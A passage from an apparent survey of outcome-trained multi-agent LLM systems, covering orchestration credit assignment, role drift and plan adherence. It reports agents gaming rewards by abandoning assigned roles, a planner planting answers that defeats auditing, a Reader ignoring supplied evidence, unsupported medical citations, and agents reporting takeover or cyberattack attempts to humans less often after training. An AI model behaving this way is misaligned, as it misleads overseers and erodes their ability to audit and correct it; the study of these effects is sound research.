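| Benchmark | One K2.5 agent | K2.5 with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (broad information gathering) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The single agent's BrowseComp score rises to 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm's, if the agent discards old material when its context fills up. Moonshot also designed the in-house tasks to reward splitting up the work. The swarm's clearest benefit is speed, since it reached a given score on WideSearch three to four and a half times faster than one agent.

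In *SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. A habit left over from the reward for creating subagents could explain this, but the test can't identify the cause.

### Separate credit for the split and the teamwork

Freezing the subagents keeps their mistakes out of the training, but the orchestrator still makes several kinds of decisions and gets one score for all of them. It might divide a task well and then assign the hardest piece to a weak subagent.

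*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) separates these decisions. Its planner, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, first divides the task into subtasks and records the dependencies between them, without any information about the available workers. A second program, the matcher, then estimates how well the workers suit each subtask from their results on similar test problems, and gives the planner six summary numbers without the workers' names. The planner then chooses how workers should handle each subtask: one alone, several whose answers are combined, a debate, a choice among candidate answers, or a draft with reviewers. Finally, the matcher picks the workers.

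For each training question, the method samples $J$ decompositions and then $k$ collaboration plans for each one, and runs them all. Let $Q_{j,l}$ be the score of plan $l$ under decomposition $j$, let $c_{j,l}$ be the number of worker calls it used, and let $\beta$ set the price of a call. The credit for a collaboration plan is

$$A^{\text{op}}_{j,l}=R_{j,l}-\frac1k\sum_{l'=1}^{k}R_{j,l'},\qquad R_{j,l}=Q_{j,l}\,e^{-\beta c_{j,l}}$$

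and the credit for a decomposition is

$$A^{\text{dec}}_{j}=\bar Q_j-\frac1J\sum_{j'=1}^{J}\bar Q_{j'}$$

where $\bar Q_j$ is the average score of the plans under decomposition $j$. A collaboration plan therefore competes only with plans for the same decomposition, and a decomposition is judged by how it does across several collaboration plans.

This example uses the Namibia question with two decompositions, two collaboration plans for each, $\beta = 0.1$ and invented scores. The clear decomposition consists of the questions "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded #1?" The vague one consists of a request for "information about Namibia's presidents" and an instruction for a worker to "pick out the answer".

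| Decomposition | Workers per subtask | Calls | Score | Score after cost | Credit to collaboration plan | Credit to decomposition | Credit if everything shared one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | One | 2 | 1 | 0.82 | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Clear | Three | 6 | 1 | 0.55 | −0.14 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Vague | One | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Vague | Three | 6 | 1 | 0.55 | +0.27 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

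In the last row, three workers make up for a poor decomposition. With one shared score, training would reinforce the vague subtasks as strongly as the clear ones. Wu and Lu's method makes vague subtasks less likely, and makes using three workers more likely when the subtasks are that vague. When the subtasks are clear, it learns to use one worker for each.

They tested the parts of the method on eight benchmarks, including MuSiQue, the source of the Namibia question.

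| Version | Average score | Worker calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Both decisions in one pass, one shared score | 48.5 | 6.29 |
| Two stages | 49.2 | 7.33 |
| Two stages, with information about workers | 49.6 | 7.52 |
| The same, with separate credit | 51.9 | 7.78 |
| Full method, with a price on calls | 51.5 | 5.35 |
| Learned decomposition, one worker for every subtask | 50.4 | 1.68 |

Separate credit gave the largest improvement, 2.3 points. The full method beat a fixed, hand-designed arrangement in which all the workers answer independently (46.0) and MAS-Orchestra, which trains one planner on a single score (49.1). When Wu and Lu replaced every worker with one the planner had never used, the planner still averaged 50.2 without retraining.

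In the last row of the table, with one worker for every subtask, the planner averaged 1.68 calls per task, so it created fewer than two subtasks on average. Wu and Lu conclude that the learned decomposition is strong on its own. But the strongest single worker averaged only 39.2 when it answered the original questions by itself, and a planner that hardly divides the work can't gain 11 points from division alone. Some of the gain probably comes from choosing a suitable worker, and some from how the planner rewords the task. Rewording could include doing part of the workers' job, such as writing Sam Nujoma's name into a subquestion, and separate credit would reward that too.

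### Changing one field and running it again

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, look for credit at a finer level. Their orchestrator writes the whole structure as a short text file in YAML, a format that people and programs can both read. Each agent has an entry with a base role from a fixed list (such as "math analyst"), a duty written for this particular task, a small, medium or large model to run on, and the names of the earlier agents whose output it receives. The whole plan earns

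$$R=R_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{\text{tok}}B_{\text{tok}}-\lambda_{\text{str}}\Omega_{\text{str}}$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ measures success, $B_{\text{tok}}$ is a bonus for using little text and $\Omega_{\text{str}}$ is a penalty for more agents, more links and longer chains.

GRPO, the group-comparison method from the opening section, applies this one reward to every word of the file. To find out which part mattered, the method also runs a copy of the plan with one change. It deletes one link between agents, replaces one tailored duty with the generic duty for that role, or moves one agent to the next smaller model. Training then favours whichever version of the changed field got the higher reward, ignoring negligible differences, and applies this extra signal only to that field.

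Suppose a plan uses a large model to check the answer, and the edited copy uses a medium one. Both produce the right answer, but the edited copy's efficiency bonus is 0.2 higher. The bonus is multiplied by $\lambda_{\text{tok}} = 1.5$, so the edited copy scores 0.3 higher overall, and training makes "medium" more likely at that point in the plan.

All three edits simplify the plan, so they can show that a link or a tailored duty isn't worth keeping, but they don't test whether the plan needs another agent or a different split. Testing that requires comparing whole plans.

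The full method averaged 90.7% across six reasoning and coding benchmarks. A fixed tree of agents, which needed no training, averaged 88.5%, so the learned structure gained only about two points on fairly easy tests. Its advantage is clearer in how much text the workers produce. Compared with GRPO alone, the one-field comparisons improved accuracy by about one point on three benchmarks and reduced the workers' text by 10% to 32%, but used about 22% more text during training.

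Training on results alone didn't get this orchestrator very far either. Chen and colleagues first trained it to imitate examples of working plans. Without that stage, it scored 48.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 84.3% for the full method. Doubling the reward's weight on the efficiency bonus lowered the MMLU score to 72.2%. So people no longer wrote the structure, but they still influenced it through the examples and the reward weights.

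### How roles shifted in Avalon-M1

Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, train all the agents together without dividing the credit among them. In their Avalon-M1 system, an agent called the CEO hires up to eight specialists, gives each a role and coordinates them through a message board and shared files. All the agents run on the same 120-billion-parameter model. Every word any agent writes receives the same advantage, based on the organisation's total reward.

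This challenges Moonshot's reason for freezing subagents. Average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps, without any estimate of what each agent contributed. The result shows that joint training can work, but it doesn't show that freezing was a mistake, because the two companies trained very different models on different tasks.

Avalon-M1 also needed more than a reward for results. Zarov and colleagues note that if serial and parallel work earn the same return, a score that ignores time gives the model no reason to prefer the faster one. They therefore stop each attempt at a time limit and count whatever reward the organisation has earned by then. The limit grew from two hours to just over five during training. They also penalise an organisation for each place it leaves unfilled, to force the model to learn to work in groups. Moonshot rewarded its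 orchestrator for creating subagents for much the same reason.

Neither the time limit nor the hiring penalty specifies who should do what, and the division of labour changed a good deal.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Team leads as a share of hires, in software-building tasks | about 1% | 11% |
| Attempts that include a peer review | 40% | 67% |
| Opening plans that divide the building work by component | 71% | 36% |
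| Opening plans that arrange building, testing and reviewing as a pipeline | 22% | 49% |

Zarov and colleagues also report that the leads became the main engineering force and information hub of their teams. These shifts aren't role drift in the sense of a module abandoning its assigned job, because the CEO assigns the roles and training could change how it did so. A careful supervisor would welcome some of the changes. For example, the agents reviewed each other's work more, even though training didn't directly reward them for it. Pressure for results can therefore build useful structure as well as weaken it, at least where checking the work improves the score.

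The gains from an organisation were uneven. With eight hires, the trained model scored 3.6 points higher on average than alone, and its score on a set of mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. It did worse on two of the three software engineering benchmarks, falling from 27.5% to 23.5% on one and from 48.3% to 41.6% on the other. A single agent with the same amount of text to think in achieved about four fifths of the overall gain, but took about three times as long.

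Zarov and colleagues also tested the agents in three dangerous scenarios. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, and at least 99% of engineer agents refused to sign a falsified safety report at every checkpoint. But as training went on, they reported problems to humans less and less often in two of the scenarios, an attempted takeover and a cyberattack. In the third, about whistleblowing, reporting fell midway through training and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded reports to outsiders, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. Supervisors may not be able to rely on agents trained this way to raise the alarm.

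### What people can still read and approve

Designers fixed part of the structure in all four systems, and the amount that a person can review before work begins varies widely.

| System | What training on results shapes | What designers fixed | What a person could read before the work starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | The number, specialisms and timing of subagents | One orchestrator above frozen subagents | Only the first batch of subtasks |
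| Wu and Lu's planner | The subtasks, their order and how workers handle them | Five ways of working together, and a separate matcher | The subtasks, then the full plan with its workers |
| COLLATOR | Duties, model sizes and links between agents | The file format, the base roles and three model sizes | The whole plan |
| Avalon-M1 | Whom to hire, what they do and how they communicate | A CEO, at most eight specialists, their tools and the message board | The CEO's opening plan |

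Wu and Lu's planner is the most convenient to review because it finishes the decomposition before anyone chooses workers. A reviewer could approve the subtasks then, and the second stage would not change them. K2.5 is the hardest to approve in advance, since its orchestrator creates subagents in response to what it finds. Each subagent also keeps its own working memory and returns only the relevant output, so a reviewer would have to open many separate records to see how the work was done.

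In Avalon-M1, a person could approve the CEO's plan, but the approval would cover only the opening arrangement because the CEO can hire and fire at any time. Messages, shared files and a full trace for each agent record the later work. But nine agents working for hours can produce far more than a supervisor could read, and Zarov and colleagues note that the agents' reasoning became more clipped as training went on.

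COLLATOR comes closest to the inspectable plans that Ought wanted. Before a plan runs, a program checks that each agent has a legal role and a duty, and that agents refer only to earlier ones. At least 99.4% of the plans passed on each benchmark. The program doesn't check whether a duty is a sensible piece of the task. The orchestrator's instructions forbid it from answering the question itself, but a duty such as "confirm that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded Sam Nujoma" would pass the check. The one-field comparison could even reinforce that duty, because replacing it with a generic one would remove the answer and might lower the score.

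## Does training on results make modules abandon their roles?

COLLATOR's instructions forbid the orchestrator to answer the question itself, and the planner prompt from the Namibia example forbids writing an answer into a subquestion. Training on correct answers can teach a model to ignore these instructions, even though they remain in the prompt. How fast that happens depends on how much breaking the rule increases the reward.

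### How a rare habit spreads

The numbers in this example are invented. A planner sometimes plants an answer, meaning that it writes a subquestion containing something the executor should have found, as in "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" At first it does this in 10% of its attempts. The executor is weak, so attempts with a planted answer succeed 90% of the time and attempts with an honest split succeed 40%.

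If $p$ is the share of attempts with a planted answer, the average score is

$$J=0.9\,p+0.4\,(1-p)=0.4+0.5\,p$$

The typical planted attempt has an advantage of $0.5(1-p)$ over this average, and the typical honest one has an advantage of $-0.5p$. At the start, when $p = 0.1$, these are +0.45 and −0.05.

Now suppose that a single weight $z$ controls the habit, with $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for planting and $-p$ for splitting honestly. The policy gradient multiplies each derivative by its advantage and averages over the two kinds of attempt:

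$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=p\cdot 0.5(1-p)\cdot(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot(-0.5p)\cdot(-p)=0.5\,p\,(1-p)$$

The 0.5 is the gap between the two success rates. As long as planting succeeds more often, the gradient is positive and the habit grows. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small while planting is rare, because few attempts show that it pays, and largest when half the attempts do it. If each update moves $z$ by four times the gradient, the habit spreads like this:

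| Updates | Attempts with a planted answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 22% | 0.51 |
| 6 | 37% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 60% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.79 |

The planner is no better at splitting questions, and the executor is no better at finding answers, but a developer who watches only the last column would think the system was learning to answer questions. The score after eight updates would also be 0.70 if planting had stayed at 10% and the success rate of honest splits had risen from 40% to 68%, so someone has to read the subquestions to tell these two systems apart.

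In real training, the planner can also get better at honest splits, which narrows the gap and weakens the push. It also learns from small samples, so with four attempts per question, only about a third of the groups would contain a planted answer at the start of training.

### The Decomposer and the Reader

Cao and colleagues tested whether this happens in two real systems. In one, a planner called the Decomposer receives a MuSiQue question with its supporting passages and writes subquestions, and an executor called the Solver answers them in order. The Decomposer is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and the Solver has only 0.5 billion. They chose a weak Solver partly because developers often pair a capable planner with a cheap executor and partly because it increases the pressure to drift from their roles.

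They trained on final answers for ten epochs (passes through the training questions), with four attempts per question, and repeated the training with three different random seeds. They used the plain policy gradient with a group average as the baseline. To test whether a module does its own job (a role-fidelity probe), they measured the share of subquestions that contained an answer entity.

Accuracy on 200 test questions rose from 0.24 to 0.55. The share of subquestions with a planted entity rose from 0.14 to 0.60, and most of that increase came within one epoch after the fourth, when the share tripled. Successive changes to the Decomposer's weights pointed in increasingly similar directions until about then, and in less similar ones afterwards. The invented example also rises slowly at first and quickly in the middle, but more smoothly.

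In one example from the study, the question is which other county borders the county that contains Imperial, Texas. The Decomposer writes a first subquestion about where Imperial is, then puts "Pecos County, Texas" into the other two subquestions instead of a placeholder. Pecos County is only an intermediate answer, and the Solver still has to name the neighbouring county. So, at least in this example, the probe counts a planner that does one of the Solver's steps, not only one that gives away the final answer. Two of the three subquestions contain the inserted name, which is close to the final average of 0.60, so a typical plan after training may well have looked like this one.

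The Decomposer took the names from the passages. When Cao and colleagues removed the passages, accuracy fell to 0.05.

The other system answers yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. One module writes a search query, a frozen keyword search finds passages, and another module, the Reader, answers from them. Both language modules are 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The Reader's instructions are to rely on the passages and to admit when they don't support an answer. It was trained first by imitation, then on final answers for ten epochs, with eight attempts per question and again three seeds. The test set had 176 questions.

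Cao and colleagues tested the Reader by altering its evidence. One question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, but the altered passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a Reader that follows its passages should now answer no. Before training on answers, the Reader's answers matched the altered evidence 86% of the time, but this share then fell steadily.

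The study reports three different final scores: 0.54 in the text and figure, 0.59 in the main table, and 0.75 in an experiment that varied the strength of a countermeasure. The 0.59 is the safest to use because it is an average of three runs at a stated epoch. A Reader that ignored the passages would score about 0.51. All three values show a decline, but its size is uncertain.

An untrained 3-billion-parameter model followed the altered evidence 66% of the time with the Reader's instructions and 58% of the time with a neutral prompt that didn't mention passages. By this measure, the Reader trained on answers was about as responsive to evidence as the untrained model with the neutral prompt.

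Cao and colleagues attribute the shift to the quality of the search. The passages are sometimes wrong, so answering from memory is often safer. The scoring probably also encourages this, since a Reader that says the passages don't settle the question scores nothing, while a guess may be right. The trained system's accuracy was 0.45, worse than chance on yes-or-no questions, so the Reader must often have given neither answer. When Cao and colleagues replaced the passage with an unrelated one, the Reader still answered 19% of the questions correctly.

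### How much of the gain was drift?

Cao and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty, Role Anchor, that keeps the effect of each module's role prompt close to what it was before training. A later section describes how the penalty works and its drawbacks. The table compares training with and without it at the end of the run.

| System | Measure | Trained on answers only | Trained with the penalty |
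|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposer and Solver | Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Decomposer and Solver | Subquestions with a planted entity | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Search and Reader | Accuracy | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Search and Reader | Answers that follow altered evidence | 0.59 | 0.87 |

With the penalty, the Decomposer system gained 0.057 in accuracy, or about 11 more correct answers out of 200. Cao and colleagues calculate that 86% of the original gain disappeared, with a spread of 19 percentage points across the three runs. They conclude that most of the apparent learning was the Decomposer doing the Solver's job.

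The 86% figure is only a rough estimate. Dividing the average gains gives 82%, so the published figure is presumably an average of the percentages for each run. The spread runs from about two thirds of the gain to more than all of it. The experiment that varied the penalty's strength also gives an accuracy of 0.35 instead of 0.30 at the same setting, which would mean that about 65% of the gain vanished.

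The penalty may also have blocked some honest learning. As Cao and colleagues strengthened it, planting fell almost steadily, but accuracy dropped and then partly recovered at the strongest setting. If the penalty affected only planting, accuracy should have kept falling. There is good evidence that planting caused most of the gain in this system, but its share could be well below 86%.

It isn't clear that drift helped the Reader. The main table shows the unrestrained system ahead by 0.067, but the experiment on the penalty's strength puts it at 0.34, below the 0.41 of a system with a light penalty. If the second result is right, the Reader drifted from its role to a worse source of answers.

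The Decomposer could drift easily because it was much more capable than the Solver, could see the passages, and needed no skill to copy a name out of them. Both experiments used small models and small test sets, and each covered one kind of question. They show that drift can happen and that accuracy can hide it, but not how common it is.

### Similar findings in other systems

Nobody seems to have repeated these two experiments yet. The closest independent result is in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied ReMA, an earlier system in which one agent plans and monitors the solution of a maths problem and another carries out the reasoning. The two agents share one model and take turns. The researchers measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and recording how much the word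 probabilities in the next message changed.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. As training on final answers continued, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. The reasoning agent often sent blank messages or copied what the planner had written. Like the Decomposer, the planner had drifted from its role and was doing the work itself.

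However, the drift brought little benefit here. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.0%, whereas a single model trained on the same kind of score reached 55.1%. On MATH500, one of the seven, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to ReMA's training formula, which divides each attempt's signal by its number of turns. If two attempts earn the same advantage, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn in the shorter attempt gets twice the weight. Training therefore favours short conversations, and an agent that contributes nothing makes a conversation shorter. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Some drift in other systems may likewise come from details of the training algorithm rather than from scoring final answers.

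A medical agent showed a drift similar to the Reader's. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to search medical sources, write a summary with citations and then answer. Training on correct answers raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of claims that had no citation, or that the cited source didn't support, from 16.5% to 31.8%. They think the model learned to answer from memory and fill in the justification afterwards. In their example, an agent recommends the right heart drug but says it reduces events by 38%, when the trial found 14%. A language model judged whether the sources supported each claim, so the exact rates depend on that judge.

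Search agents can also make the opposite mistake and trust what they retrieve too much. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages, leaving the passage with the true answer in place. Search-R1, an agent trained on exact matches with the correct answer, switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The model it was trained from did so four to five percentage points less often. Agents resisted the copies much better when they had found the true passage.

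After training, the Reader relied less on its passages, and Search-R1 relied slightly more on them. Both results make sense if training favours whichever source gave correct answers on the training questions. Search-R1 trained on clean text, where the first passage to state an answer was usually right.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often an agent declined to answer after they had deleted the evidence. Training Qwen2.5-7B on exact matches cut this from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 updates, in three runs. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. An agent whose answer is right with probability $p$ expects $p-(1-p)\lambda$ from answering, which is better than declining when

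$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the agent should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Ordinary scoring sets $\lambda$ to 0, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. A module whose job is to say "the evidence doesn't settle this" can then only lower the expected score by saying so.

Other reports offer less evidence. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a 3-billion-parameter search agent that learned to prefer passages with easily copied answers over more informative ones. In *Plan Before Search* (2026), one small model kept writing plans in the correct format while its reasoning stopped following the planned subquestions, though that training run failed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that two search agents trained on answers scored only 0.56 and 0.59 for how well their reasoning matched what they had retrieved. Without scores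 from before training, those figures can't show that training was the cause.

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) covers models that translate a planning puzzle into a formal description for a solver program. When training rewarded only the solver's success, the models often made the puzzle easier, for example by weakening its goal. A prompting method without this training led to similar mistakes, so the training isn't the only cause.

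### Evidence that roles can survive

Some systems kept their division of labour. PilotRL's plan-quality grade held up when training switched to results, though it doesn't measure who did the work. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a decomposer for maths problems that wrote about two subquestions per problem, in roughly 60 tokens, with no keywords from the final answer. That is encouraging, but a check for the final answer would miss a subquestion that gave away an intermediate answer, like Pecos County. The maths problems also had no passages to copy from.

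Researchers disagree about whether modules should share weights. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared a searcher and an answer writer that shared one trained add-on to a Qwen3-8B model with a pair that had separate add-ons. The separate pair did slightly worse early on and then better, which the paper attributes to growing specialisation. In *Planner Matters!* (2026), training a planner and an actor jointly on shared weights gave 48.8% success on Amazon tasks, compared with 68.3% when only the planner was trained. The paper attributes the gap to "role confusion", although joint training tied on one other kind of task and did better on another. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* argues instead that separate models have more freedom to drift.

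The first two papers' conclusions about what happened to the roles rest mainly on success rates, which Cao and colleagues found misleading. Sharing weights can't be the deciding factor, because drift occurred both in the Decomposer, which had a separate add-on, and in ReMA's agents, which shared all their weights.

Much less is known about large systems. The clearest sign that they face the same pressure is what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which Kimi K2.5's orchestrator stops delegating, but Moonshot describes it as a failure that it designed the training to prevent. Avalon-M1's roles shifted during training, but its CEO was free to reassign them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists free-riding, where one agent does almost nothing and still gets the shared reward, among five failures that recur across published systems. A probe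 like the altered passages, run before and after training, is still missing for a frontier model.

### Older cases

Stuhlmüller and Byun predicted in 2022 that training all the parts of a system on one metric would weaken their intended roles. Two earlier lines of research had found something similar.

One study examined neural module networks, which turn a sentence into a small program and run it with trained modules. To check whether all the dogs in a picture are black, the program has a `find` module locate the dogs, a `filter` module keep the black ones and a `count` module count each set. Training usually scores only the final true-or-false answer. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) had experts mark the correct output of every module on 536 examples, then compared the modules' outputs with the experts'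 answers. They supplied correct programs, so any error came from the modules.

The table shows results for several designs. A perfect agreement score is 1, but limits in detecting objects cap it at 0.89.

| Design | Accuracy | Agreement with the modules' intended outputs |
|---|---|---|
| `count` is a flexible network with access to image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` only adds up the probabilities it receives | 68.4% | 0.28 |
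| `count` also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with other modules trained on their own jobs and shown only their own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate design had the least meaningful modules. Its `count` module had access to the image and could do the work of `find` and `filter`, so training could succeed without teaching those two modules their jobs. In other cases `find` apparently looked for llamas that were eating when its job was to find all the llamas. But these modules had never done their named jobs, so training did not make them abandon those jobs.

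Language drift is the closer precedent, because the models began with the right behaviour. Researchers train agents to write ordinary language and then fine-tune them on a task they solve by exchanging messages. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, found that when training rewards only task success, the messages can move far from natural language. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) gives an example in which an agent used "tree" to mean the ground. The partner can learn the new meaning, so the task score doesn't fall, but a person reading the messages would misunderstand them.

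Today's planners start from much stronger language models. Cao and colleagues' Decomposer still wrote fluent English after it had drifted, and fluency can make drift harder to notice. For example, "Which counties are located near Pecos County, Texas?" looks like a good subquestion.

### Does drift matter if the answers are right?

If the goal is correct answers, the version of the Decomposer and Solver that gets 55% is better than the one that gets 30%. A Reader that falls back on memory when its search fails might also be behaving sensibly. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains models to rely on memory when retrieved text is misleading, and reports large gains on questions where the two conflict. On this view, the designer divided the work only to get correct answers, and training found a better way to get them.

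Cao and colleagues answer that designers choose roles for reasons the accuracy score doesn't measure. Their best example is the Reader. An organisation adds search to a model because facts change and the model hasn't memorised everything. For such an organisation, the altered passages simulate a changed world, and there the drifted Reader gets 59% right while the restrained one gets 87%. Answering from memory does well on the test set only because the test set matches what the model learned. The people who deploy the system should decide whether it follows the documents or the model's memory when the two disagree, but training on answers determines this without their input.

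Their case about the Decomposer is weaker. They say that planting defeats the purpose of splitting the work, which is to run parts in parallel, give them to cheaper models and audit each step. But a subquestion that uses "#1" has to wait for the first answer, and planting a name in its place would let the two run in parallel. Planting also made the cheap Solver more useful. If the larger model has to read all the passages anyway, though, it's unclear why it shouldn't answer the question directly.

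The argument about auditing is stronger. A reader of the drifted plan can see the name Pecos County, but nobody can check where it came from because there is no record of the system finding it.

Cao and colleagues also suspect that gains from drift are fragile and may not carry over to a new Solver or to unfamiliar questions. They didn't test this, and results from older work on module networks are mixed. On picture questions, Subramanian and colleagues tested three designs on programs that were longer or combined modules in new ways, and the design with the least meaningful modules tended to do best. On text questions, they trained on "most" and "greater than" and tested on "least" and "less than". The score was 32.3 when training used only final answers and 78.3 when it also supervised the modules' outputs.

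## Do agents carry out the plan they are given?

Cao and colleagues' Decomposer left its role because training changed its weights. An agent can also depart from its plan when its weights stay fixed. On the Namibia question, for example, a user might approve a plan to find the first president and then look up his successor, but the executor might answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba" from memory without searching. Plan adherence is the degree to which an agent's actions match its plan.

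Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, which leave a record of every command. SWE-agent is an open-source program that lets a language model open files, edit code and run tests to fix a reported bug, or issue. Its standard instructions include a four-phase plan:

1. Navigation (N): find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction (R): write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch (P): edit the code.
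4. Validation (V): run tests to check the edit.

The software does not enforce this plan. In *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,991 attempts by SWE-agent running on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. None of these is among today's strongest models. The agents worked on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects, and on a small part of the harder SWE-bench Pro. Each agent worked under eight versions of the plan.

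### Scoring an attempt against the plan

The researchers' software labels each action with its phase and then calculates three scores.

- *Coverage* is the share of planned phases that appear at least once.
- *Order* is based on the step at which each phase first appears. The software lists these step numbers in the plan's order, finds the largest set that rises from left to right, and divides its size by the number of planned phases.
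- *Fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that the agent either planned or performed. It falls when the agent does a kind of work that isn't in the plan.

The overall score is the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together:

$$\text{compliance}=(\text{coverage}\times\text{order}\times\text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

In one of the study's examples, the agent wrote and ran reproduction tests (R) in steps 1 to 4, first read the code (N) at step 5, first edited it (P) at step 8 and first validated (V) at step 10. The plan's order was N, R, P, V, which gives the step numbers 5, 1, 8 and 10. At most three of these (1, 8 and 10) are in increasing order, so the order score is 3/4. The table compares this attempt with two others, assuming that the agent did no unplanned work in this one.

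| Phases in the order they first appear | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance | Fixed the issue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, R, P, V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| R, N, P, V | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 | No |
| N, P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | No |

Skipping a phase lowers an agent's scores for both coverage and order. Unplanned work of a single kind lowers fidelity to 0.8 whether the agent does it once or fifty times. The labels record that an agent ran a test but not whether the test was any good, so an agent can score 1 with careless work.

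### Four models and eight plans

The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small usually went through the four phases in order but added a lot of unplanned work. GPT-5 mini also added unplanned work and often skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 had a fidelity score of 0.99, but it often omitted phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least overall.

Some of the unplanned work was useful. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran the project's existing tests, which can catch an edit that breaks something else. Doing so lowers the fidelity score, even though a good engineer would probably do the same.

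Liu and colleagues then changed the plan to see how the agents would respond.

| Plan | What the agents did | Effect on the number of issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Devstral-small mostly kept the standard phases, GPT-5 mini often dropped reproduction, and the DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched | Fell for all four models, slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and most for DeepSeek-R1 |
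| Reproduction removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced bugs | Fell for all four |
| Validation removed | DeepSeek-V3 adapted easily, since it tends to skip validation anyway | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini and slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | GPT-5 mini ran them first, and Devstral-small ran them after navigation | Little change for those two, a larger fall for DeepSeek-V3 |
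| Summary of changes added at the end | Most agents otherwise worked as before | Little change, except for a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first | Moderate fall for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, no reliable change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely | Rose for all four |

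Agents without a plan seem to fall back on habits from training, which differ between agents. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini did only slightly worse without the plan, apparently because their habits resembled it. DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the standard plan but lost the most performance without it, so a plan may help even an agent that doesn't appear to follow it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than no plan. The best example is GPT-5 mini, which did nearly as well with no plan as with the standard one but much worse with a plan that left out only validation. Perhaps an agent given three steps assumes the list is complete, while an agent with no plan decides for itself when to test. The DeepSeek-R1 results are weaker evidence, since the model's score fell largely because it could no longer operate the software. It wrote its commands in the wrong format on 349 of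 the 500 issues with reproduction removed and on 413 with the summary added.

In the experiment with reordered phases, Devstral-small was told to work in the order N, P, R, V but kept to its usual order of N, R, P, V, which gives an order score of 0.75. Its usual order was probably better, because a failing test helps to confirm where the bug is. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the instruction and went straight from navigation (N) to patching (P). It fixed 196 issues instead of 191, but the gain disappeared among issues with repeatable results, where its fix rate went from 38.3% to 38%.

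Chance had a large effect on all of these results. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, GPT-5 mini had the same outcome every time on 401 of the 500 issues, DeepSeek-V3 on 323, Devstral-small on 308 and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. The overall pattern held on the issues with consistent outcomes, but small differences between plans mean little.

### When is a departure a mistake?

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly more in the attempts that fixed the issue. DeepSeek-V3 also complied more in its successful attempts, but that difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 mini complied slightly less in its successful attempts, which could also be due to chance.

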